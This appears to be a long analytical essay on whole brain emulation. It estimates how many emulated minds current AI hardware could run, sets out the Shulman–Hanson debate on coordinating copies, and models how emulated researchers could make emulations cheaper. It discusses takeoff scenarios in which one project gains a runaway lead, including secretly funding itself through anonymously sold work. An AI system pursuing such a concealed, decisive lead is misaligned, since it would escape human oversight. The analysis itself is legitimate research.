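The Roadmap estimates that a level 4 emulation would fill 8,000 terabytes, so sending a copy over one 400-gigabit-per-second link would take almost two days. A data centre that used thousands of links at once could send it in a minute or two. Each copy would also need its own computing power, and Shulman expected hardware to replace the supply of experts as the limit on what a project could do.

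### How many copies could run on the first day

Dividing the installed computing power by the amount one emulation needs gives a rough estimate of how many copies could run at once. One reader of davidad's 2023 plan assumed an installed total of 10²² operations a second.

The total is now higher. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that companies had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so those chips had a combined peak of about 4 × 10²² operations a second. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that this peak grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, it would reach about 10²³ by the end of 2026.

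| Computing power (operations a second) | Copies at level 4 | Copies at level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²², the older assumption | 10,000 | 1 | One copy at 1/1,000 of human speed |
| 4 × 10²², all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 40,000 | 4 | One copy at 1/250 of human speed |
| 10²³, projected for the end of 2026 | 100,000 | 10 | One copy at 1/100 of human speed |

The real numbers would probably be far lower than these upper limits. Chips take months to install, so Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were operating at the end of 2025. Many of those would be idle at any moment. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* guesses only 10 to 30% of China's AI chips are running at a given time, because the rest are in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet fully online. An emulation project could use some of the idle chips, but not the ones still in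 transit.

An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, which may be too few to track a neuron's voltage accurately. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that a chip's peak rate usually falls in proportion to the length of the numbers it works on. If emulations needed 32-bit numbers, every figure in the table would shrink to a quarter.

Memory reduces the number of emulations much more. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one level 4 emulation would fill 100,000 of them, and 20 million H100s would hold only 200 emulations. The chips would have enough processing power to run each emulation about 200 times faster than a person, if the links between chips could keep up. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimated that an emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. By that estimate, the same 20 million chips would run 500 to 2,000 emulations at up to five times human speed.

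AI forecasters face the same problem. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses the speed at which chips can read their memory, rather than their peak operations, to estimate how many AI research agents could run at once. Epoch AI warns that its conversion to H100s is most accurate for training AI models, where processing is usually the limit. Even estimates that allow for memory can be too high. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch AI tested one of Nvidia's newest chips on a real language model and measured about half the throughput it had calculated.

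Copies of one person might need less memory than this suggests. They all start with the same synapses, so a data centre could store the scan once and record only each copy's changes. This would work best for copies that run for only an hour or two, because a copy that kept learning would gradually need its own version of most synapses. The number of emulations could also grow faster than peak operations. Li found that capacity for running AI agents, which depends heavily on memory, grew 4.6-fold in a year when peak operations grew 2.6-fold.

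A single project would have only part of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in December 2025, slightly more than any other AI developer. That much hardware would hold 17 emulations by the Roadmap's memory figure, or about 40 to 170 by the memo's. A project that size could staff a small research institute with copies of its best scientist but couldn't replace a profession.

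Shulman's month of work is far beyond all of these figures. A million level 4 emulations at a thousand times human speed would need 10²⁷ operations a second, about 25,000 times the combined peak performance of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If computing power doubled every two years, the world would have that much in about 29 years. At the recent 2.6-fold annual growth, it would take about 11 years. Epoch AI doubts that this growth can last without enormous economic changes, because spending on AI hardware and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

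Premise 3, that hardware makes gains in speed and number gradual, looks fairly safe if somebody completes an emulation soon. It looks much weaker if the model of the neuron takes another thirty years, because the hardware to run a million copies might already exist by then.

### What a group of copies could do

In his 2010 paper on superorganisms, Shulman explained how copies could do more than the same number of separate people. Most of his methods depend on copies that accept being deleted. He thought many people might accept this, because some already believe that they survive in anyone who shares their memories and character. For them, deleting a copy after a day would be no worse than forgetting an evening out.

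The simplest method, which Salamon also suggested, is to restart an emulation from a save made when it was most productive. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, since human productivity varies a great deal with tiredness, boredom and distraction. For longer work, the owner would take a new save after the emulation had learned what the task required. For example, an emulated lawyer could spend a month reading the documents in a large case. Her employer could then save her while she remembered them best, and have a hundred copies each draft a different section of the argument. A human team would have to divide up the reading, so nobody would know the whole case.

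Restarting from a good saved state raises output only once, while better training could raise it repeatedly. An owner could teach a thousand copies of the same accountant in a thousand different ways, test them, and use the best as the template for the next round. Schools can't run this experiment because their pupils differ from the start and can't be returned to the same starting point to try another method. Shulman noted that some methods might work only for the person they were tested on, which would give an advantage to owners with many copies of one person.

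Copies could also trust each other more easily than strangers can, given the loyalty tests and regular resets that Shulman had described in 2008. He thought a government could use such copies to staff an army or a police force, with one copy watching every other resident. He also thought two countries that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors, made up of copies loyal to each side. If the inspectors were regularly reset to an earlier saved state, neither country would have to worry about what they had learned on its territory.

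The drawback of this safeguard is that a copy restored from an old save loses the skills it has learned since. If an owner reset researchers every week to keep them loyal, they would know the previous week's results only from their notes.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered the paper in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He agreed that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubted that shared values were an easy way to get it. Organisms and institutions enforce shared values much better on small scales than on large ones. Values are more alike within one brain than within a family, and within a team than within a nation. Even people who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly, for example if two of them go to fetch the same tool.

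Hanson objected to the single template because it may be hard to combine what different copies learn. If one copy of an engineer spends five years on bridges and another spends five years on engines, there may be no easy way to merge their brains into one engineer with both sets of skills. The owner can keep both as separate templates, but their values may drift apart. Alternatively, the owner can choose whichever copy does best on average, but that copy may be much worse at each job than the specialist. Hanson concluded that an organisation built from short-lived copies of one central emulation would innovate much less.

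He also doubted that anyone could make people much more loyal without damaging something else, such as their mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long favoured loyalty to a team. He thought property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains that Shulman described. An emulation could agree before being copied that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its computing. Its owners would need property rights anyway, to stop other groups from stealing from its copies or enslaving them.

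Contracts are a good answer for firms in a country with working courts, but are less convincing for Shulman's examples of war and treaties, where no court can enforce the agreement. The objection about merging seems stronger, and it also points to a difference between emulations and de novo AI. Developers can train many copies of a neural network on different data and combine what they learn into one set of numbers, while copies of a brain would have to teach each other, as people do.

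In a note added to the post, Hanson expected all the workers in some range of jobs to be copies of one intensively trained emulation. He thought this would help them coordinate a little better, but saw no reason for it to produce unity on a much larger scale. His disagreement with Shulman therefore matters most for whether a takeoff would be local. A thousand rival firms, each with a thousand copies, might do as much research as one group of a million, but no single firm would control the results.

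### Whether a million great researchers would be a superintelligence

A million copies of a great mathematician, each able to work full time, would very likely outperform any group of mathematicians that exists today. That would make them a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. It is harder to say whether their research would go anything like a million times faster than one person's.

Copies of one mind might duplicate each other's work, so adding more of them may not speed up research proportionally. *Academia x Industry* (2026) warns that research groups working in parallel risk making the same discoveries, which lowers the return on their spending. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) similarly argues that in AI research, ten thousand people following one approach don't explore ten thousand directions. It also found that each breakthrough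 since AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that greatly improved image recognition, made room for more ideas but that researchers then used them up faster.

Economists describe both duplication and the using up of ideas with a formula. In the version that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses, the growth rate of technology is

g = αS^λ / A^β

where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology they have already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to parallel researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is below 1, some of the extra effort goes to waste. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

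The paper sets λ to 3/4, so a million researchers make progress about 32,000 times as fast as one, and doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 68%. It sets β to 2.4, so each doubling of technology takes about 5.3 times as much work as the one before.

Suppose a field's researchers would double its technology in twenty years, and copying makes them a thousand times more numerous. Progress at first becomes about 178 times faster, so the first doubling takes 41 days. The second takes about seven months, the third a little over three years, and the fourth more than sixteen. After twenty years the field has achieved about four doublings instead of one. People outside the field would see an extremely fast first year and then a long slowdown, unless the number of copies kept growing.

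Both exponents are uncertain. The paper's figures come from the American economy, where it is hard to tell whether progress slowed because researchers duplicated each other's work or because ideas ran out. If duplication had no effect, β would be 3.1 and each doubling would take 8.6 times as much work as the last. Some economists disagree that ideas are getting harder to find. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists their reasons, including faulty measurement and the possibility that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) acknowledges that research gets harder, but suggests that automating it could increase output so much that the growing difficulty would slow progress only slightly. The calculation above partly supports this, because the growing difficulty makes little difference in the first two months.

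Duplicated effort also affects how an owner should divide up hardware. With a λ of 3/4, a thousand researchers at human speed make progress 178 times as fast as one researcher. The same hardware could run one researcher a thousand times faster, without duplicated effort. Ten researchers at a hundred times human speed would make progress about 560 times as fast. So speed is better for work that is mostly thinking, while more copies are better for work that is mostly waiting for experiments, because a hundred people can watch a hundred experiments at once.

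### Identical blind spots

Nobody has measured λ for copies of one person. It might be higher than for strangers, since copies could divide a problem without rivalry and would understand each other's notes. But it might well be lower, because copies who start with the same memories will tend to have the same first idea.

The closest thing to a mass-copied mind today is a language model, because one trained network answers millions of people. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a study of essays in which each extra essay by an AI system added fewer new ideas than each extra essay by a person, and the gap widened as the number of essays grew. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* reports that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics that scientists study shrinks by 4.6%. This narrowing is weaker evidence about copying, because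 these scientists may simply be moving to subjects with plenty of data. Copies of a person would also grow less alike with experience, unless their owner kept restarting them from one save.

Shared blind spots do the most harm when copies check each other's work. If ten unrelated reviewers each have an even chance of noticing a flaw in a proof, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. If all ten are copies of one person who never learned the relevant idea, they will probably all miss it.

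### When more minds can replace a better one

Many scientific problems need only one success. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a proof, a million independent attempts would find it 63% of the time. If the proof requires an idea that the researcher could never have, p is zero and more copies don't help. The formula also assumes that the attempts differ, but copies started from the same saved state might repeat the same attempt.

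Someone also has to identify which attempts succeeded. A computer can check formal proofs, so it could find the one success among the million mathematicians' attempts. Most research is harder to check. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) cites a project in which AI systems generated about 5,000 scientific ideas, of which only 21 led to real innovations, and warns that testing ideas on this scale is often too expensive for academic laboratories. At the same success rate, a million emulated scientists who each had one idea a day would produce about 4,200 good ideas daily, but finding them would take a million tests a day.

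In some problems, progress depends on the quality of the best attempt. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky guessed that the speed of evolutionary improvement might grow only with the logarithm of the population, up to a maximum. He assumed that the benefits of useful mutations follow an exponential distribution, in which large benefits are much rarer than small ones. If the value of research ideas followed the same distribution, the best of a thousand independent ideas would be about 7.5 times as valuable as an average one, and the best of a million about 14 times. Going from a thousand copies to a million would therefore only about double the value of the best idea. Yudkowsky warned that other kinds of search may not follow this pattern.

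More copies can therefore make up for lower ability in work that people can divide and check, such as searching software for security flaws, testing thousands of materials or going through the cases of a long proof. They are much less useful as a substitute when progress depends on one new concept that the original person is unlikely to think of, or when nobody can tell a good answer from a plausible one. A project could reduce the problem by scanning more people. If it had hardware for a million emulations, a thousand copies each of a thousand different scientists would probably make more discoveries than a million copies of the best one, even if most of the scientists were slightly less able.

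## Whether an emulated brain is too hard to understand to improve

A team can copy a brain without being able to explain how it works, so nobody would know what to change to make the emulation cleverer. The emulation wouldn't know either, just as people don't know how their own neurons produce a thought. Even a million copies of an emulated mathematician can't find a proof that depends on an idea she could never have. Her owners would need a better mathematician, and they might not know how to make one.

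Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared emulation to porting software, or moving a program to a different kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language can do this line by line without understanding what the program does. Someone who ported a tax program this way would have a working copy but might not know how to add next year's rules.

If this is right, premise 2 is safe: no cheap step leads from the first emulation to a better kind of mind.

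### What inspecting an emulation would teach

Neuroscientists could study an emulation far more thoroughly than a living brain. They could pause it, read the state of any neuron, and rerun the same second of thought with one synapse changed. In the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky published, Shulman expected such experiments to show precisely how human minds work, which would help researchers write an AI by hand.

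Hanson expects much less from them. Salamon had compared the brain to spaghetti code, but a programmer can at least read that. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, an email exchange about his book, Hanson (2016) compares the brain to spaghetti *object* code, the raw machine instructions left after a computer has stripped out the names and comments written for human readers. Even with dozens of old financial programs in this form, all doing similar jobs, he argues that it would be very hard to work out how to write a general financial system. Rafal Smigrodzki, his correspondent, replied that emulations won't be much like today's software, so the analogy is tricky to rely on.

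The task in Hanson's example is also harder than improvement requires. A programmer who couldn't rewrite an old banking program might still find the number it uses as an interest rate and change it. A brain may have a few settings like this, such as how readily its synapses change with experience. But intelligence probably depends on many parts, so changing one setting might not help much.

Language models give some support to Hanson's pessimism. Researchers can read every number in a model and rerun it as often as they like, yet they still can't explain most of what it does. Complete access to an emulated brain might likewise give them a lot of data but very little understanding, at least for some years.

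### Chalmers's extendible methods

The philosopher Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that human-level AI would lead to AI more intelligent than any person. His argument relies on people having an extendible method, "a method that can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". People can already create human-level intelligence by having children, but this method isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent.

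Chalmers then writes, "Another method that is not obviously extendible is brain emulation." He argues that better copying stops helping beyond a certain point. For example, if a blurred scan left out some of an emulated accountant's memories, a sharper scan might restore them, but a scan ten times sharper than that would produce the same accountant.

He allows that emulations that ran fast or in large groups might create a more intelligent AI much sooner than people could. Engineers might also learn to modify emulated brains enough to make them more intelligent, or learn general lessons about thinking from studying them. He concludes only that emulation "will not on its own suffice" for intelligence above the human level, so some other method would have to supplement it. In a talk that The New Atlantis reported, he said more flatly that emulation is not an extendible method. The paper's caution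 seems better justified, because although scanning is not extendible, people can do more with a brain running on a computer than scan it again.

Chalmers also thinks that a method that isn't extendible would, within decades, help people find one that is. Sandberg's forecast of slow upgrading could therefore be right even if Chalmers's argument is sound. Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence, so a world full of emulations running a thousand times faster than people could change enormously before anyone had extended anything in his sense.

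### Cheaper emulations and cleverer ones

An efficiency gain lets the same mind run on less hardware, while a quality gain makes the mind more capable. If engineers halve the computing that an emulated accountant needs, her owner can run two copies of her, or one at twice the speed, but neither option will let her understand anything she couldn't before.

Efficiency gains are much easier to test than quality gains. Engineers can give the same problems to the detailed emulation and the more efficient one, and look for differences. To test a quality gain, they would need problems that the original can't solve but whose answers they can check, because they have no smarter emulation to compare the new one with. That is possible in mathematics or programming, but much harder for business judgement, where it may take years to find out which version was right.

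Hanson expected early, easy gains in the efficiency of emulations, but not in their quality. He thought reorganising minds would be very hard, though a society made enormously rich by emulations might manage it. Yudkowsky had argued that a thousandfold efficiency gain would bring the power to upgrade emulations too, and he used a bird to explain why. He thought that claiming somebody could copy a whole bird into a computer was a much weaker claim than saying they could then make the copy several orders of magnitude more efficient without understanding how the bird works.

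Hanson's reply about needless detail also applies to the bird. Engineers could stop simulating the chemistry of digestion and still have a bird that flies, even if they knew nothing about aerodynamics.

The Roadmap estimates that moving from level 5 to level 4 cuts the computing requirement ten-thousandfold, because the engineers no longer track the electrical state of each small compartment of a neuron. They would need to know a lot about single neurons but nothing about how the accountant reasons. This step alone could easily account for Hanson's several orders of magnitude.

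Efficiency gains beyond level 4, by contrast, would require engineers to replace whole groups of neurons with something simpler that does the same job, so they would need to know what the job is. Yudkowsky's objection then becomes convincing, because a team that knows what a piece of cortex computes may well be able to make it compute more. Whether large efficiency gains imply quality gains therefore depends on how detailed the first emulation is. If it already runs at level 4, a further thousandfold gain in efficiency would be strong evidence that its makers understand it.

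Even removing detail would teach the engineers something. Suppose they find they can ignore forty chemicals, but a small error in the forty-first ruins the accountant's memory for names. They still can't explain her memory, but they have found a part of the brain model that affects it, and they could try changing that part.

Shortcuts could also make emulations slightly less able without anyone noticing. A test for sanity would probably miss a shortcut that reduces an emulation's ability by 1%. Twenty such shortcuts, if their effects multiplied, would leave her with about 82% of her original ability. The cheapest emulations on the market might then be sane but somewhat less able.

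### Improvement without understanding

Salamon suggested imitating evolution by trial and error. Engineers would save an emulation, change one thing in a copy, run the copy, and test it against unaltered copies. If the altered copy did better, they would save it and start the next round from there, and if it did worse, they would discard it and go back to the original.

Shulman expected changes that imitate drugs, neurosurgery and genetic differences. He thought most altered copies would be impaired or mentally ill, but that a few might be more productive.

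Simulated drugs would be the quickest changes to test. Engineers could apply a simulated stimulant to a single region of the brain at an exact dose, whereas a real one reaches every organ, and they could undo its effects by restoring a save. But the brain model must include whatever the drug acts on. A level 4 emulation tracks no chemicals, so the engineers would have to know how the drug changes each kind of neuron and imitate those changes. Leaving out chemistry to make emulations cheaper would therefore remove some of the easiest things to adjust.

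Engineers could also make the synapses change more readily. An emulated accountant might then learn a new tax code in a week instead of a month. But new memories could overwrite old ones more quickly, and she might not notice for months that she was forgetting former clients.

Engineers might want to add neurons, since an emulation has no skull to limit the size of its brain, but they would have to decide what to connect the new neurons to. Random connections might only add noise to circuits that already work, and the brain could need years of experience to learn to use the extra cells. At a thousand times human speed, ten years of experience would take less than four days, but the owner would still have to pay for ten years' worth of computation.

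Genetic changes look promising because many small genetic differences contribute to the differences in people's abilities. But many of the relevant genes act while the brain is growing, so altering them in an adult would be too late. The engineers would have to raise an emulated child. Hanson thought in 1994 that early emulation technology probably couldn't create a baby's brain from scratch, or even scan a child's brain and model its development correctly.

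Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists adding new mental modules among the ways a digital mind could improve itself. This might require less understanding of the brain than rewriting its old parts. Hanson noted in 1994 that evolution mostly left the brain's old systems alone and built new ones around them. Engineers might similarly give an emulation a direct link to a calculator or a database. Biological people already use both through a screen, so the gain would depend on how much faster the direct link was. Engineers would also have to find out how the brain represents numbers before an emulation could send one to the calculator.

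Sotala's list also includes changing a mind's motivation. An accountant who never got bored might do far more work without being any better at the hardest parts of it. That would probably be valuable to her employer, but it would not be much of a step towards superintelligence.

Trial and error can also get stuck at a brain that every small change makes worse, even if a very different design would be far better. Chalmers mentions the possibility that human minds are at such a local maximum, with no easy path to more intelligent ones, but he finds it fairly implausible. One reason to agree with him is that the brain had to evolve to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. An emulation has neither limit, so some changes that harmed our ancestors might be useful in a computer. But a project that scans only the ablest people would start close to the best that small changes have produced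 so far, so further improvements might be unusually scarce.

### How long the trials would take

Small improvements are hard to detect because even identical copies do better on some days than on others. By a standard rule of thumb, a fair test needs about

n = 16(σ/δ)²

copies in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of their scores and δ is the improvement to detect. If copies typically vary by 10 points and an alteration adds 2, the engineers need about 400 altered copies and 400 unaltered ones. If it adds 10 points, 16 of each are enough.

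Suppose a project has a thousand alterations to test, and each takes five subjective years to show its full effect. With 400 copies for each alteration, the trials would take two million subjective years. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could at best hold about 200 level 4 emulations and run them at 200 times human speed, which gives 40,000 subjective years per calendar year. The trials would occupy all those chips for fifty years.

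A sensible project would begin with a short test, running one copy of each alteration for a month, which would take less than a day of calendar time, and dropping the alterations that caused obvious damage. If ten survived, their full trials would take between six and seven months. With 22 times as much hardware, the project could run every copy at once and finish in nine days.

Researchers using the quick test would also discard any change that does harm at first and good later. Extra neurons, for example, might well confuse an emulation for the first year. Quick trial and error would therefore favour simulated drugs and other changes that work immediately, and these seem less likely to produce a much better mind.

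Even if none of the thousand alterations did anything, about 25 would look like improvements by chance at the usual 5% significance level, so the engineers would have to repeat the trials that appeared to succeed. Alterations that help separately might also make an emulation ill when combined, and twenty useful ones can form 190 pairs.

This suggests that trial and error would be slow if emulation arrived while computing was scarce, and could be quite fast if it arrived after decades of cheap hardware, even though the brain would be equally hard to understand in both cases.

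### The copies who are harmed

In the example above, the month-long test would produce 990 damaged people. The full trials would use another 4,400, and the project would presumably delete most of them after five years to make room for the next round.

Yudkowsky thought Hanson's plan to cut corners on running emulations was already completely unethical, and complained that an economist should mention when a company's plans involve "torture and murder". Hanson answered that he didn't find it obviously wrong to experiment on a willing emulated volunteer, or on oneself. But the volunteer agrees before the alteration, and the confused or frightened copy who has to live with the result may no longer want what the original agreed to. People who would accept thousands of damaged copies of themselves are also probably not the most cautious people to put in charge of changing human minds.

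Laws against these experiments might slow improvement more than the brain's complexity does, if governments could enforce them. Hanson's 1994 essay gives reason to doubt that they could. He imagined investors changing emulations' values with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, and rerunning the experiment from the same starting point until it worked. He didn't recommend this, and suspected that people's values already vary enough to make it unnecessary, but he thought that if it worked, somebody would probably do it. Shulman similarly warned that competition could force owners to adopt alterations that raise productivity but also increase the risk of insanity or changed values.

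Changes to an emulation's values could be especially hard to catch. A test in accountancy shows whether an altered emulation is good at accountancy, but not whether she still cares about her clients. Salamon warned that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast". A project that took this risk seriously would have to observe each altered copy for much longer before trusting her, so careful projects would improve their emulations more slowly than careless ones.

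### Why training works for neural networks

Nobody understands large neural networks very well either, yet developers keep improving them. During training, a computer measures how wrong the network's output is and calculates how a tiny change to each of the network's numbers would affect the error. It then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The developers don't need to know what any particular number does. They can usually get a more capable network by making it larger and training it on more data.

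A mind's opacity can't by itself prevent people from improving it. In 2010 Chalmers thought machine learning was likely to be an extendible method, because people could improve the learning algorithm or run the learning process for longer. Progress in language models since then supports him.

A copied brain is different because its makers have the result of a learning process without the process itself. Developers who want a network twice as large can train a new one from random numbers, but neuroscientists can't grow a larger emulation that way, and they can't find a skilled adult with twice as many neurons to scan.

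The nearest equivalent would be to raise a larger brain from infancy. Simulating twenty years of life at level 4 would take about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. At 200 times human speed, this would take five or six weeks and use about 0.5% of the AI chips that companies had sold by the end of 2025. Researchers would therefore have enough computing power, but they would also need an accurate model of how a brain grows, which a scan of an adult doesn't provide. With such a model, they could vary the genes or the number of neurons, raise a new generation every couple of months, and keep the most successful designs. That would be an extendible method, but the children would be new people without anyone else's memories or skills, so they wouldn't be emulations of anyone.

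Developers might also train the adult emulation directly, as they train an artificial neural network. This requires calculating how small changes to each synapse affect the output, which is difficult for neurons that either fire or don't, because a tiny change usually has no effect but occasionally produces an extra spike. Researchers have found ways around this problem for much smaller networks.

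Keeping the person intact would probably be harder. Training would adjust the same synapses that hold the accountant's memories and character. Neural networks often lose old skills when developers train them on something new, and developers can prevent this by mixing in some of the old training data. Nobody has a recording of everything the accountant saw and did in forty years, so her owners couldn't do the same.

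An owner who didn't care about preserving the accountant could use her scan only as the starting point for a network, and train it for as long as its performance kept improving, even if nothing of her was left at the end. The result would be neuromorphic AI. Its abilities wouldn't need to stay near the human level, and there would be no reason to expect it to share human motives. Emulations might therefore stay at human quality mainly because their owners wanted to keep them human.

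## When emulations do the research that makes emulations cheaper

Once a firm can run an emulated engineer for less than it pays a human one, it can obviously use her to make emulations cheaper still. If she and her colleagues halve the hardware each of them needs, the firm can run twice as many of them, and the larger team may find the next saving sooner. This doesn't require smarter emulations, so even if brains are too messy to upgrade, the number of emulations could grow much faster than the world's supply of computers, contrary to premise 3.

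### Shulman's model

Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, described this loop with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving emulation design. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing the project has, which he treats as fixed in the short run. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on s. The project therefore has h·e(s) researchers at work, and its knowledge grows at the rate

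ds/dt = h·e(s).

Shulman didn't choose a formula for e(s). The simplest is e = s^b, which means that each time total research doubles, efficiency doubles b times. If s₀ is the knowledge at the start and b is not 1, the solution is

s(t) = [s₀^(1−b) + (1−b)ht]^(1/(1−b)).

The project's knowledge, s, grows at a proportional rate of h·s^(b−1). If b is below 1, this rate falls as knowledge accumulates but never reaches zero. If b is exactly 1, the rate stays constant and knowledge grows exponentially, with s = s₀·exp(ht). If b is above 1, the rate keeps rising, and s becomes infinite at a finite time, t = s₀^(1−b)/((b−1)h).

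Suppose a project has spent 10,000 researcher-years on its software when it first has enough hardware to run 10,000 emulated researchers. At their initial pace, these researchers would match all the earlier work in a year. The table shows how fast they would make emulations cheaper.

| b | First three doublings of efficiency take | Time until emulations are 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 4 and 8 years | About 2,000 years |
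| 1 | 8.3 months each | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 3.5, 2.5 and 1.8 months | 11.6 months |

If b is 2, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after twelve months. No real project could achieve that, but the model could still be roughly right about the first eleven months.

### What ten times the hardware does

Shulman thought the outcome was very sensitive to hardware. For knowledge to double at a steady pace, he wrote, e would have to be a very specific function of s, and a different function for each value of h. With much less hardware, progress would "slow to a crawl", and with ten times more, "you get an immediate explosion of improvement in software".

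The equations don't support this claim as it stands. If we measure time as h·t instead of in years, h drops out of the model, so whether there is an explosion depends only on the shape of e(s). Ten times the hardware takes the project through the same stages ten times faster. With b at 0.5, the first three doublings take 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 months instead of 2, 4 and 8 years, but each still takes twice as long as the one before. With b at 1, growth is exponential for any amount of hardware, so Shulman needs a different function for each value of h only if he wants the same doubling time in every case.

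A threshold in h requires adding something that runs at its own pace in calendar time, such as human staff. Suppose the project employs 1,000 people and has hardware for 100 emulations. Doubling efficiency raises the research team from 1,100 to 1,200, or by 9%. With ten times the hardware, the same improvement raises it from 2,000 to 3,000, or by 50%. This is probably close to what Shulman had in mind, because he says elsewhere in the post that a software improvement adds little research power when the hardware base is small. But human staff only delay the feedback, and an explosion still requires b to exceed 1.

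Knowledge that goes out of date would produce the sharp threshold Shulman describes. Suppose 10% of what the project knows becomes useless each year, perhaps because chips change, and b is 2. If the emulated researchers add only 5% a year, the project slowly loses knowledge. With ten times the hardware, they add 50% a year at first, and knowledge becomes infinite in the model after about two years and three months. So Shulman's claim can be true, but only if knowledge goes out of date in this way and b is above 1.

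Speed still matters, even if the stages are the same. In the volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky, the economist James Miller suggested that a group with $300 million should rent computers at off-peak hours instead of buying them. If it needed only a thousand hours, it could use roughly $3 billion worth of hardware. In the example above, a project with b at 2 and ten times the hardware would reach the model's infinity in 876 hours, within a single rental. With b at 0.5, the same rental would make emulations only 57% more efficient.

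Shulman expected a government to go much further and give the project a large part of the country's server farms, enough to run "many millions" of copies immediately. Once emulations cost less than engineers, a rich country could afford a million of them. At $100,000 a year each, they would cost $100 billion a year. But all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would hold between 200 and 2,000 emulations, so hardware or software would have to improve enormously before his scenario could begin.

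### What the model leaves out

Efficiency can't rise forever, because a working brain model will always need some memory and computation. Suppose the limit is a thousandfold gain. With b at 2, the project reaches it in under a year and then has ten million researchers instead of 10,000, each about as able as before. The explosion in the size of the workforce then ends, because the number of emulations can grow only as fast as the hardware.

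The emulated researchers also need hardware for experiments. To find out whether a shortcut is safe, they have to run an emulation that uses it, on machines that could have run another researcher. Because the test subjects are emulations too, anything that reduces the hardware a researcher needs reduces the hardware most experiments need by the same factor. A project that always used half its hardware for tests would run at half speed, but b would be unchanged.

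Testing time is harder to reduce. If engineers must watch each new version for one subjective year before trusting it, and early emulations run at five times human speed, every round of testing takes 73 days. Ten doublings of efficiency, one per round, would take at least two years, however many copies worked on them. At a thousand times human speed, each round would take less than nine hours and the limit would hardly matter.

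Parallel researchers also duplicate each other's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accounts for this with an exponent of 3/4. Applying the same exponent here changes the model to ds/dt = (h·e)^(3/4). Ten times the hardware then makes research only 5.6 times faster, and the threshold for an explosion rises from b = 1 to b = 4/3.

### Whether one project would run away with the lead

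Shulman thought the first project with cheap emulations could leave everyone else behind. In the model, whether this happens depends on b. Suppose two projects have the same hardware as in the table, and one starts six months before the other. With b at 0.5, the leader's emulations are 25% more efficient when the second project starts, but only 4% more efficient ten years later. With b at 1, they stay 65% more efficient indefinitely. With b at 2, they are four times as efficient when the second project starts and about 49 times as efficient five months later.

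Hanson expected efficiency gains to become hard to find quite soon, which fits his expectation of small leads. But his main reply to Shulman was about costs. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he called the argument "a basic economic confusion". A firm that can make a product for less than it sells for gets rich, but other rich firms can also pay for research. Yudkowsky answered that whoever has the cheapest emulations gets the cheapest research done, and Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost.

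Hanson argued that using your own product costs you what you could have earned by selling it. Suppose it costs the leader $30,000 a year to run an emulated engineer whom other firms would rent for $100,000. If the leader uses her in its laboratory, it gives up the $100,000. A rival who rents her pays the same, so the leader has no advantage in research. Yudkowsky replied that the leader still gets its emulations "wholesale instead of retail", and that this advantage compounds. Hanson answered that if buying from yourself were such a good deal, firms would combine into huge cooperatives and trade with each other at wholesale prices. He said conglomerates are usually less efficient than the smaller firms one could break them into.

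Hanson's argument works if the leader rents its engineers to anyone who wants them, but a leader that wants to stay ahead wouldn't rent them to rivals. The rivals would then have to hire people at $100,000, while the leader paid $30,000 for the same work, and $15,000 after the next doubling of efficiency. The argument also overstates what the leader gives up by keeping its engineers to itself. A firm that is the only supplier of emulated engineers can't rent out a million of them without driving down the price. Beyond a certain number, renting out one more brings in very little, so keeping that engineer in the laboratory costs the leader little more than the electricity and hardware.

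Shulman argued that as long as only one project knows how to make cheap emulations, it gets a far higher return on research spending than anyone else. Once it sells the technology, it can't rely on patents for protection, and profits fall as competitors enter. A firm interested only in money might therefore spend some time improving its emulations before selling any. He thought it could secretly pay for this work by having fast emulations write music, books and computer games, which an existing company would sell online without saying who made them.

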